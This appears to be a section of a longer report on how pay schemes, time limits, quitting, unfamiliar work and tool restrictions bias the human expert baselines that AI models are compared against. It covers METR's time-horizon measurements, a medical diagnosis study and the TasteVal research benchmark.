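Gneezy and Rustichini also asked 53 other students to act as employers, who would earn a shekel for each question a test-taker got right. They could offer the test-taker a tenth of that shekel as a bonus or offer no bonus. Forty-six chose to offer it, which on average would have cost them both the bonus and the income from questions the test-taker would otherwise have got right. Evaluators who offer baseline participants a token bonus could easily make the same mistake.

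### Pupils in the United States and Shanghai

Low effort can distort a comparison between groups if one group is already trying hard. Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Success in Education*, tested this with 25 mathematics questions from PISA, an international school assessment with no consequences for the pupils who take it. Some pupils took the test without pay. Others received an envelope containing $25, or a similar sum in Chinese currency, and lost a dollar for each question they got wrong or left blank. They learned about the money just before they started, so it could affect only their effort during the test.

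The version published in 2019 covered 447 pupils in the United States and 656 in Shanghai. The American pupils averaged 10.2 questions without the money and 1.3 more with it, a gain of about five percentage points or a fifth of a standard deviation. The money made no clear difference in Shanghai, where unpaid pupils already averaged 20.5. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Putting forth their best effort?* (2019), the explanation is that the Shanghai pupils were more motivated to do well whatever the stakes.

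So the unpaid test overstated the difference in mathematical ability between these pupils by roughly an eighth, but most of the gap was not due to the lack of pay. The six schools weren't a representative sample of either place, so there is little reason to expect exactly the same fraction elsewhere.

Unpaid American pupils left many more questions blank in the second half of the test. In the 2017 analysis, paying pupils raised the share of second-half questions they attempted by about ten percentage points. Paid pupils also got more of their attempted questions right, so they weren't just guessing more. Experts working through a long benchmark may put in less effort toward the end too, and if the questions always come in the same order, the last topics will look the hardest for people.

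Payment raised scores most among pupils near the American average. Pupils far below it also attempted more questions, but they didn't know enough mathematics to gain much. Experts usually have the knowledge, so not trying may lower their scores more than it lowers a novice's.

### The retracted study of motivation and IQ

In 2011, Angela Duckworth and colleagues reported what appeared to be a much larger effect. They pooled 46 samples, totaling 2,008 people, and found that material rewards raised IQ scores by 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly ten points (quoted in Bet On It's *What Is IQ*). If rewards raised experts' scores as much, many of the leads that models have over them could disappear.

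Duckworth and colleagues retracted the paper in May 2025. Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025) explains that one of their sources was a 1978 study by the psychologist Stephen Breuning, who had claimed large gains from rewards such as record albums and portable radios. Breuning's study supplied almost a quarter of the pooled data. A government investigation found in 1987 that he had fabricated results in other work, and a journal withdrew the 1978 study after a complaint by Russell Warne, another psychologist.

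*The Impact of Motivation on IQ* (Warne, 2025) reports the new figures from the retraction notice. Without Breuning's study, the effect falls to 0.47 standard deviations. The remaining studies also show strong signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and omit null ones. Adjusting for this bias lowers the estimate to 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points, which is no longer statistically significant. Warne is chief scientist at a company that sells an online IQ test and so has an interest in showing that motivation doesn't matter, but these figures are Duckworth and colleagues' own.

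Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac had found almost the same effect in 2022. In three randomised trials with more than 1,200 adults, payment raised scores by about 0.17 standard deviations, and larger payments did not raise them more than smaller ones. *A moderate financial incentive can increase effort* reported an earlier experiment with 99 adults, in which payment increased self-reported effort but not scores.

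Bates (2025), in *Is Trying Harder Enough?*, went further and argued that effort has no effect on such scores. In two trials, 500 and 1,237 adults took a three-minute test of paper-folding puzzles. After a first attempt, half the participants could earn £2 by improving their score by at least one question. The bonus raised the effort people said they would make, but that effort had no significant effect on scores in either trial.

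This evidence is too weak to support the conclusion. In the larger trial, the estimated effect of effort on scores was positive but very imprecise. Multiplying it by the effect of the bonus on effort suggests that the bonus raised scores by about 0.1 standard deviations, but a gain of 0.2 would also fit the data. So the trials are compatible with the small effect that Bates and Gignac found earlier.

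Bates also found that effort ratings people gave after a test correlated with their scores at 0.24, while ratings the same people gave beforehand correlated at only 0.03. People seem to infer their effort partly from how well they think they did. A questionnaire at the end of a baseline can therefore make low scorers seem to have made little effort when they actually tried but found the questions too hard.

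It's unclear how far these results apply to experts on long tasks. *The Importance of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation for Measuring IQ* (2013) models test-taking as a decision about how much time to invest in each question, and found that payment made people invest more time and do better. People can save much more time by slacking on a half-hour question than on a three-minute test, so the IQ trials probably understate how much pay can improve performance on long tasks.

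### What each payment scheme rewards

Suppose an expert normally earns $150 an hour and agrees to answer ten benchmark questions. The expert would get 80% right if they spent 30 minutes on each question, but 50% if they spent five.

A flat fee pays experts the same however carefully they work, so it gives them a financial reason to rush. For example, an expert who usually charges $150 an hour might be paid $750 for a test that takes five hours of careful work. If the expert finishes in 50 minutes, they still get the $750 and can earn another $625 elsewhere in the time left over, for a total of $1,375. If rushing lowers the expert's score from 80% to 50%, a model that scores 65% goes from 15 points behind the expert to 15 points ahead.

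An hourly rate removes this problem if it equals what the expert could earn elsewhere, because the expert then loses no money by spending another 25 minutes on a question. If the expert could earn $150 an hour elsewhere, a rate of $100 still costs them $50 for each extra hour, which gives them a reason to stop early. They gain by working slowly if the rate is $200. Slow work does little harm to the score, but it makes any measurement of how long the work takes unreliable.

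A bonus for each correct answer, paid on top of the flat fee, rewards care directly, but it may have to be large. The extra 25 minutes on a question costs this expert $62.50 in lost earnings and raises the chance of being right by 30 percentage points. The bonus has to exceed $62.50 ÷ 0.3, or about $208 per correct answer, for the extra time to be worth it financially. For a student who could earn $15 an hour, the threshold is about $21. A bonus that worked well in a student experiment could therefore have no effect on a surgeon's effort.

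Such a bonus also rewards guessing, which is fair if the model answers every question too. Fines for wrong answers discourage guessing. If a right answer earns $10 and a wrong one costs $10, an expert who is 40% sure expects to lose $2 by answering and will leave the question blank. A model that is equally sure but faces no fine will answer and be right 40% of the time, so it scores higher on such questions without knowing more. In the pupils' experiment, blanks cost as much as errors, so the penalty gave pupils no reason to leave a question blank. When the session has a fixed length, a bonus per answer also encourages people to skip hard questions, as on ARC-AGI-2.

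A prize for the top scorer rewards people for taking risks. On an open-ended task, a safe method might reliably earn 70 points, while a bold one earns 100 points three times in ten and 20 otherwise, for an average of 44. Someone who thinks winning will take more than 90 points should choose the bold method. This lowers the group's mean but raises its best score, so a prize could suit an evaluator who wants to know what the best expert can do. People who doubt that they can win have little reason to try. Camerer and Hogarth note that economists avoid such prizes because of the incentive to gamble, though at the time nobody had tested very carefully whether people respond that way.

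Speed bonuses, which the AI evaluation group METR has used in its timed baselines, reward people for skipping checks. They can also encourage quitting. If the bonus is for finishing within an hour, a person who is still stuck after 70 minutes has lost it and may see little point in carrying on. Paying the bonus only for correct work helps, as long as the grading catches the errors a hurried expert missed.

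These calculations assume, wrongly, that people care only about money. Camerer and Hogarth describe a review by Bonner, Young and Hastie that compared flat fees, payment per item, quotas, prizes and other schemes in the laboratory and found little systematic difference between them. The calculations can show which behavior each scheme encourages, but not how much people will change what they do.

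### What is different about experts

Experts can often earn much more elsewhere, but other motives can make up for low pay. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Bet On It's essay, says that people make a good effort on unpaid IQ tests because "people try out of pride". Specialists may feel this pride more strongly than students, particularly on questions about their own subject. Experts may also find the questions interesting, and people who volunteer for studies tend to like the work.

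But baseliners usually take part anonymously. A doctor who gives careless advice at work may harm a patient and damage their own career, while a careless answer in a baseline lowers an average by a fraction of a point. Curiosity may also last for ten questions but not a hundred. An evaluator who relies on it will attract people who enjoy tests. These people may also be better at tests than their colleagues, which would bias the baseline upwards.

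Paying experts to practice may be a better use of the budget than raising their hourly rate. Camerer and Hogarth guess that one session of experience with a task improves performance about as much as doubling or tripling the pay. Much of their evidence comes from simulated markets and auctions, but a cardiologist who has never seen a benchmark's answer format would plausibly score higher after a paid practice session than with another $50 an hour.

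### Comparisons with AI at both extremes

The 2023 comparison of ChatGPT with unpaid doctors on Reddit shows how experts answer when they have almost nothing at stake. Across the study's 195 exchanges, raters found 45% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors'. Collins found replies in the data such as "The answer simply is no.." to someone worried about arm pain when sneezing. ChatGPT's answers were much longer and always opened with a statement of concern.

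Low effort is an obvious explanation for replies like that, but the study can't show how much of the gap it accounts for, because nobody paid a second group of doctors to answer the same questions at length. Brief replies may also be appropriate on a forum, and raters may have preferred longer answers regardless of content. Paying doctors to spend ten minutes on each reply would have been a fairly cheap way to tell these explanations apart.

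At the other extreme, the persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues offered £1,000 bonuses, and the Harvard working paper on peer review also used well-paid experts. Models outperformed people in both, so poor motivation can't be the general explanation for AI leads. These studies don't show how much the money helped, though, because everyone in the human groups could earn it and the persuaders also had coaching and practice.

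### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned experts to different pay on a test that an AI model also took. Such an experiment would directly measure how much of a model's lead depends on how the experts are paid. The simplest version would pay half the experts a flat fee and the other half the same fee plus a substantial bonus for correct answers, and give both groups the same questions, tools and time limit.

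The main obstacle is the number of experts needed. If the bonus raises scores by 0.2 standard deviations, as in the American schools, a trial needs about 390 experts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Letting each expert answer half the questions under each scheme, in random order, would reduce the total to about 120 experts if scores on the two halves correlate at 0.7. Most expert baselines have far fewer than 120 participants. A trial with 40 experts could reliably detect only a large effect, so a null result would not rule out a smaller one.

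Until someone runs such a trial, the existing experiments give a rough idea of how large the effect might be. If experts' scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations equals four points. That could reverse a model's narrow win but not a lead of 20 points. The Haifa bonus raised scores by about half a standard deviation, which would be ten points on the same benchmark, mainly because some of the students on a flat fee had barely tried. The effect might be larger still on tasks that take hours, because people can save far more time by giving up.

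## Timed baselines and the effects of cut-offs, quitting and unfamiliar work

Some expert baselines record how long people take instead of how many questions they get right. If people quit, run out of time or have never done this kind of work, the recorded times can differ greatly from the time an experienced, willing person would need.

The best-known timed baselines come from METR, which uses them to calculate AI models' time horizons. If METR's human times are too long, models seem able to complete longer tasks than they can, while times that are too short make models look less capable than they are.

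### From human times to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method with 170 tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six of the tasks, such as choosing which file probably contains a password, take a few seconds, and most of the rest take between a minute and 30 hours.

For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. A program scored each result, and the length of a task is the geometric mean time of the attempts that passed.

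The geometric mean of three times is the cube root of their product. A few very slow people raise it less than they raise an ordinary average, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicted models' success better. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the paper's main authors estimated that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

For seven machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench, METR simply sets the task length at eight hours, the time people had to get the best score they could. A model succeeds if it matches the average score of those who worked seven to nine hours.

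Each model attempts every task about eight times. METR then fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes. If every human time doubled, h would double too, although the model's results would be unchanged.

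In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The 110 minutes refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### What makes human times too short

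Suppose five qualified people would need 3, 5, 7, 12 and 20 hours to finish a task, but the evaluator stops everyone after eight hours. The geometric mean of the three successful times is 4.7 hours. If all five people had finished, it would have been 7.6 hours. A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of this difficulty would therefore get a time horizon of 4.7 hours instead of 7.6.

The two slowest people's times are censored, meaning the evaluator knows only that they exceed eight hours. Counting them as exactly eight hours gives a geometric mean of 5.8 hours, which is still too low.

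Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, makes better use of unfinished runs. The simplest version tracks the share of people still working. In this example, 80% are still working after the first person finishes at three hours, 60% after five hours and 40% after seven. The estimated median is seven hours, when the share first falls below half, and this matches the true median.

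Estimating the geometric mean requires an assumption about how long the unfinished runs would have taken. METR's baseline times are roughly log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. The log-normal curve that best fits the three finishing times and two unfinished runs has a geometric mean of about 6.8 hours, which is below 7.6 but much closer to it than 4.7 is.

These calculations assume that people who stop at a given point would have needed as long, on average, as those who keep working. A fixed eight-hour limit doesn't violate this assumption because it applies to everyone. But suppose the person who needs 12 hours realises this and quits after one hour, and the person who needs 20 hours quits after two. The simple method then estimates a median of five hours, the same as if the evaluator had ignored both of them.

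On METR's tasks that take a minute or more, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues left out the failures partly because measuring how success rises with time on every task would have required many more attempts. They also thought that people often failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom or interruptions. They acknowledge that excluding failures makes the measured times too short, especially for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

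*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28–47%. The right correction could be larger if people tended to quit when they saw that a task would take them long. It could be smaller if many of them lacked the necessary expertise, because their failures would then be weak evidence of how long a qualified person would need.

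Dropping tasks that people fail also shortens measured times. METR removed five of its original 71 very short tasks because more than one person had failed them, but this hardly affects a time horizon of several hours. An evaluator who dropped every task that nobody finished in a day would remove much of the hardest work, and the remaining times would understate how long the job takes experts.

METR's pay scheme gave people a reason to quit. Witkin reports in *Against the METR graph* that participants earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Anyone who completed a task received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on it. The fastest person received a further bonus of their full hourly rate multiplied by that average.

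Suppose a participant earns $80 an hour and tasks take five hours on average, so the bonus for success is $200. If they are stuck and have a 20% chance of finishing in the next five hours, their expected bonus from staying is $40. On a new task with a 70% chance of success, it is $140. The hourly pay is the same for both, so quitting for the new task raises their expected earnings by $100.

This matches the explanation from Kwa and colleagues, who write that the scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up so that they could earn more on other tasks. They calculated the baseliners' own 50% horizon in the same way as a model's and got only about 1.5 hours, which they consider artificially low. METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. Their explanation is plausible, but it means these data can't support a claim that a model is more reliable than professionals.

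A reanalysis of METR's data shows how fragile such a claim would be. It compared a model's success curve with the baseliners' curve and found the task length at which they cross, below which the model is more reliable than the baseliners. The crossing point was 269 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

The reanalysis then assumed that people with better incentives would complete 50% of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% implied by the baseliners' curve. This moved Claude's crossing point from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes. Claude's own success rate on 16-hour tasks works out to about 33%, above the 22% but below the 50%. The first crossing point is so large because Claude's curve and the baseliners' curve are almost parallel, so a small change in either moves it enormously. Neither crossing point is a useful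 measurement, but the comparison shows that whether Claude looked better than experts on day-long tasks depended on how hard the experts had tried.

### What makes human times too long

Unfamiliar work has the opposite effect. Kwa and colleagues compared outside baseliners with maintainers who already knew the code. Both groups fixed real problems in one of METR's code repositories, and maintainers graded the results.

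| Problem | Maintainer | Outside baseliner | Grade for the outsider's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | ready to use |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | needed changes first |
| Issue 9-2 | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (slightly different version) | ready to use |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | usable, with minor quibbles |

The outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and one still had no usable solution. Some had to look up a tool or a statistical method that the maintainers used all the time.

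Dividing all of METR's human times by a number in this range would be a mistake, because there were only four comparisons, all on one repository, and METR designed its benchmark tasks to require much less background knowledge. But lack of familiarity also affected those tasks. In 50 recordings that METR reviewed, baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to use a particular networking command. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR now says that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take.

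Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Reading time may help to explain this strange result. If someone spends half of a ten-minute task reading instructions, the task's length is a poor measure of how hard the work is. In their analysis, a model needs to improve much less to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

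Whether outsiders are the wrong comparison depends on what the time horizon is used for. Models' success rates on METR's own code fitted the outsiders' times much better than the maintainers'. Issue 11, which asked for simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer five minutes, but AI agents never completed it in about 30 attempts. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelance contractor could do in two hours.

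*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* objects that most software development depends on knowledge of a particular project, so models should be compared with people who have that knowledge. This is right if a company wants to know whether AI can replace its current programmers. A company that needs someone for a single, self-contained job would learn more from METR's comparison with outsiders. It is a mistake to read a five-hour horizon as five hours of an experienced employee's work. In Witkin's example, such an employee might finish the task in one hour.

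Witkin also argues that hourly pay made the baseline times too long, because only the fastest person on each task received a speed bonus and everyone else earned more by going slowly. But a person who finishes early can start another task, earn the same hourly rate and have a chance at another bonus. Hourly pay therefore rewards slow work mainly when there is no other task to move on to, and METR's contractors apparently had other tasks, since they quit some to try others.

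His criticism of the sample is better supported. METR recruited the 140 participants mainly through its employees' professional networks, and each task had only a few attempts, typically about four according to Nguyen and Fithian. A couple of unusually slow or fast people can therefore change a task's measured length considerably, though it isn't obvious whether people from METR's network would be faster or slower than other engineers.

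When METR has no reliable human times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian found that it did so for 29% of the 228 tasks in its later set. The share is much higher among the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that people completed timed baselines for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Estimates will tend to be too long if the testers who supply them earn more for longer tasks.

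A March 2026 note by METR measured the noise in timed human runs and in estimates of task length. About 80% of individual runs were within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. Noise doesn't make the average task look longer, but most of the tasks ranked as longest are probably shorter than they look, because they rank there partly due to slow runs or high estimates.

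The note estimates that correcting for this would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon would fall from about 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes. A simpler check, which counts every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight, lowers recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

The 30% reduction would roughly cancel the 28–47% increase from counting failed attempts. This is reassuring about the size of METR's figures, but the cancellation is partly luck. The two corrections come from separate analyses with different methods, and METR's March note had not yet accounted for failed attempts.

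Better models make the problem worse because their time horizons depend on the tasks with the least reliable human times. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours from its 228 tasks are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, but those lengths are again estimates.

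### Errors in human times and the growth trend

People often defend METR's graph by arguing that errors in human times matter little because the growth rate is the important result. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, the correct horizons are half those reported, but they still double every seven months. Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving the horizons would delay the projected arrival of the first model with a one-month horizon by only about 0.6 years.

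Witkin replies that the error probably varies by task. A specialist can't do a one-minute task much faster than another engineer, but might do a ten-hour task in two hours. If so, the longest human times are the most inflated, and the true growth in horizons is slower than METR's graph shows.

Suppose METR's times are right for one-minute tasks but four times too long for tasks measured at 16 hours, with the error growing steadily in between. An increase in measured horizon from one minute to 16 hours would appear to be 9.9 doublings, but the true increase would be from one minute to four hours, or 7.9 doublings. If the measured doubling time were seven months, the true doubling time would be about 8.8 months, a fairly small change.

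The same fourfold error distorts the trend much more over a shorter range. Suppose the times are right at one hour and four times too long at 16 hours. The four measured doublings from one hour to 16 are then only two real ones, so the true doubling time is twice the measured one. The long-run trend since 2019 is therefore much less sensitive to such errors than any estimate of recent acceleration. In its January 2026 note, METR likewise expects the huge range of task lengths to protect the long-run trend, but accepts that errors in the longest tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

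Kwa and colleagues found possible evidence that unfamiliarity with the code lengthens baseline times in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Its annotators estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's baseliners, who were unfamiliar with the code, took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four problems marked as taking less than 15 minutes. But on two problems marked as one to four hours, they took two to three hours, as predicted.

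When these guesses were used as human times, models' horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with about every 143 days for recent models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the annotators' short guesses for easy problems may explain the difference, because they lower the older models' horizons and make later progress look faster. Other differences between the two sets of tasks could also have contributed.

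ErnestScribbler varied METR's human times in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler did not test the important possibility that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners, which would make long tasks look too short and the growth in horizons look too slow.

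Witkin's criticisms are good reasons not to trust a statement like "this model has a five-hour horizon" to within a factor of two or three. But the problems he identifies would have to be much more serious to explain the rise from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to nearly two hours for o3 in 2025, so he goes too far in concluding that it is impossible to draw meaningful conclusions from the graph.

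### Doctors without search engines or colleagues

Limits on tools can make experts perform worse even if they have plenty of time. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) compared AI with American and British physicians who had a median of 12 years' experience. The physicians worked without search engines or help from colleagues.

The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. A physician or model starts with a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate language model with access to the full case file supplies the results. After the physician or model commits to a diagnosis, another language model compares it with the published one. The researchers also total the cost of the tests and add $300 for each visit.

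| Test-taker | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Microsoft's system, using o3 | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| Microsoft's system, set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Including the cost is a good idea because it stops a model from winning simply by ordering every test. It also shows that o3's accuracy was expensive until Microsoft's system made it more selective. But the comparison covers only spending on the patient, leaving out the cost of running the AI and the time a physician spends thinking.

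Banning search engines makes sense because the journal had published the cases with their diagnoses, and a physician could have found the answer by searching for a few unusual symptoms. Models may also have seen published cases in training, which is partly why the researchers reserved the 56 most recent cases for a final test. But a general ban also removes the drug references and medical articles that a doctor might check before ordering an expensive test. Evaluators could instead give physicians an offline medical library, or use unpublished cases and allow any search.

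The physicians' lack of colleagues is harder to justify, because the AI had a simulated team. Microsoft's system has one language model play five doctors who debate what to do next. One, for example, keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, and another looks for evidence against the leading one. The physicians had nobody to ask and couldn't refer patients to a specialist, even though referral is one of the most useful things a physician can do with a difficult case.

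A search engine and a colleague probably would not have closed a gap of 60 percentage points, and o3 scored nearly as high without the simulated team. But the study can't show how much they would have narrowed it. Its results support the claim that AI diagnosed these cases far better than general physicians working alone from memory. A hospital would need a different comparison to find out whether AI does better than its doctors do at work.

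### Equal minutes, equal money or normal conditions

Models work much faster than people, so giving both the same number of minutes can be unfair. Equal time limits make sense if the real task has a deadline, as in an emergency department. Otherwise, the evaluator's choice of limit can determine whether people or models score higher, as it did on RE-Bench.

Equal limits on human time work better for comparing teams that all include people. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for training a language model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The time limit is fair here because the two groups differ only in which AI they use.

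Giving models and people equal budgets usually favours the models. Kwa and colleagues compared the cost of AI runs with the pay of a software engineer who earns $143.61 an hour. More than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what the engineer would have earned for the same task. Suppose an AI attempt at a one-hour task costs $10 and succeeds half the time. The engineer's pay for that hour would cover 14 attempts, and if the attempts were independent, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

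Real attempts are not independent. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, which took people 90 minutes to three hours. It always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would mostly help on the tasks with mixed results, so they might raise the success rate from 50% to about 67%, but not much higher.

Someone also has to grade the attempts to find the successful one. The maintainers of METR's code took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade each solution. Grading 14 solutions would therefore take 49 minutes and cost about $117 at the engineer's rate, on top of the $140 for the attempts themselves. If the $140 budget covers both, it pays for only seven attempts. An equal-money comparison that leaves out grading heavily favors AI, except on tasks that a program can grade.

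Comparing models and experts at equal cost is sensible for someone deciding what to buy, but it's a poor way to measure skill. If a developer halves its prices, its model can make twice as many attempts on the same budget and may overtake the experts without having improved.

A comparison of skill should instead give each side enough time that more would hardly help. METR came close to this for the AI agents, whose computing budgets were large enough that their success rates had stopped rising. But the people had at most eight paid hours per task and a financial reason to leave early. Giving people enough time is expensive, though some evaluators have tried. *TasteVal*, for example, paid for study time before the test.

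If the decision is whether to replace or assist experts with AI, an evaluation should usually test both under normal working conditions. In a hospital, doctors would have their usual references, colleagues and appointment times, and the AI would have the data and supervision it would get in use. Their time and budgets don't need to be equal, because they won't be equal in practice. The evaluator also needs to decide whether the experts' usual tools include AI. METR allowed AI tools on RE-Bench, and Kwa and colleagues note that this may have raised the human scores.

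## Trials of recruited experts against models on open-ended work

Three evaluations from October and November 2026 avoided many of the problems described so far. One paid AI researchers for about 67 hours' work each, another used peer reviewers whose work was rated highly by authors and journal editors, and the third held models to the standard an employer sets for its own staff. Models beat the people in the first two and fell short in the third. That difference comes partly from the kind of work and partly from how each evaluation turned expert work into a score for models to beat.

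### TasteVal's 24 researchers

*TasteVal*, the test of judgement in experimental research, has eight tasks. One example task, published but not used in the test, is to choose the best training text for a small language model from a large pool of unfiltered web pages. The person or model under test proposes experiments, and an AI coder, Claude Opus 4.8, runs them on a single processor and reports the results without knowing who proposed them. The final score is measured on hidden test data and does not depend on anyone's opinion of the work.

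Each of the 24 baseliners had done research directly related to their task, and they had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They earned an average of $119 an hour. Before starting, they spent their paid reading time writing a short literature review.

People and models had the same limits of 40 hours of processor time and 120 hours overall. The 40 hours counted only while the processor was busy, so a person could think overnight without using any of them. No baseliner reached the 120-hour limit, so the kind of cut-off that distorted METR's human times had little effect here.

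The main result is a ratio called the compute multiplier. If the experts need 40 hours of processor time to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 (mostly salary) for a person's.

On a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.14, with an interval of 1.01 to 1.31. Its multiplier of 2.3 therefore doesn't mean that its solutions were 2.3 times as good. Extra processor time usually brings diminishing gains, so a small lead in score can equal a large saving in time. For example, if each doubling of processor time adds 0.12 to the score, a lead of 0.14 is equivalent to having about 2.2 times as much processor time.

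The same arithmetic magnifies any bias in the human scores. If poor instructions or an awkward interface lowered the experts' scores by 0.12, the model's multiplier would double.

There are signs that inexperience at writing proposals put people at a disadvantage. An automatic monitor rejected about 12% of the experiments people proposed, but only about 2% of those from Opus 5.5. Most of the people's rejected proposals left out details the coder needed. People's rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of processor time than in the first ten, so they were still learning how to write proposals during the test. Rejected proposals used no processor time, and *TasteVal* reasonably concludes that the rejections aren't clear evidence of an unfair test. An inexpensive paid practice task would have settled whether the test was unfair.

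Working through an AI coder may also have held the baseliners back, since they may be used to looking at their own code and data. Opus 4.8 did about as well when it did a whole task alone as when it only designed the experiments, with multipliers of 0.80 and 0.84, but nobody ran this check on the baseliners.

The figure of 2.3 is also partly indirect. Once a model passes the experts' best score, a direct comparison measures only how quickly it reached that score, not how much further it went. The researchers therefore compared Opus 5.5 with the best runs of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and converted the result using other models that they could compare with both Opus 5.0 and the experts. The conversion rate varied by as much as ninefold between tasks. Opus 5.5 also leads narrowly on the final scores, which need no conversion.

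### How the best of several attempts raises a baseline

The expert baseline in *TasteVal* is the best human attempt at each task, out of an average of three (24 attempts over eight tasks). The model's score is an average over six runs. This difference favours the experts if the aim is to compare the model with a typical expert.

The size of the advantage follows from order statistics, the mathematics of ranked samples. Let two experts' scores X₁ and X₂ be independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The higher score equals their average plus half the gap between them:

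max(X₁, X₂) = (X₁ + X₂)/2 + |X₁ − X₂|/2.

The difference between two experts' scores, X₁ − X₂, has a standard deviation of σ√2, so the gap between them averages 2σ/√π. The better score is on average half that gap above the mean, which is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. With three experts, the best score is on average 3σ/(2√π), or about 0.85σ, above the mean.

| Attempts | Average height of the best attempt above the mean | Standard deviation of the best attempt | Standard deviation of the average |
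|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.83σ | 0.71σ |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 0.75σ | 0.58σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.67σ | 0.45σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.59σ | 0.32σ |

If experts average 60 points with a standard deviation of 20, a model that scores 65 beats the average expert by five points. On average, it trails the better of two experts by about six points and the best of three by about 12. If an evaluator compares models with the top expert on each task, models therefore need a higher score to win on tasks for which more experts were recruited.

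*TasteVal* reports a large variation in human performance but doesn't use it to estimate the model's advantage over a typical expert. If an expert one standard deviation above the average needs half as much processor time, the best of three experts would be about 1.8 times as efficient as a typical expert, and Opus 5.5 would be about four times as efficient. Comparing the model with the best human attempt makes its win more impressive, provided that the experts were working near their best.

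Luck affects which expert comes first, so the best attempt may not come from the best expert. If luck accounts for half of the variance in scores, the top scorer among three experts would on average score 0.85σ above the mean on the first try but only 0.42σ above it on a second. A model that loses to the best attempt could therefore still beat every participant if they all tried again.

Luck also affects which model scores highest, and Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models that *TasteVal* tested. Three other models scored above the experts in the main experiment, with multipliers of 1.29 to 1.72, but their intervals all include 1, which would mean a tie with the experts.

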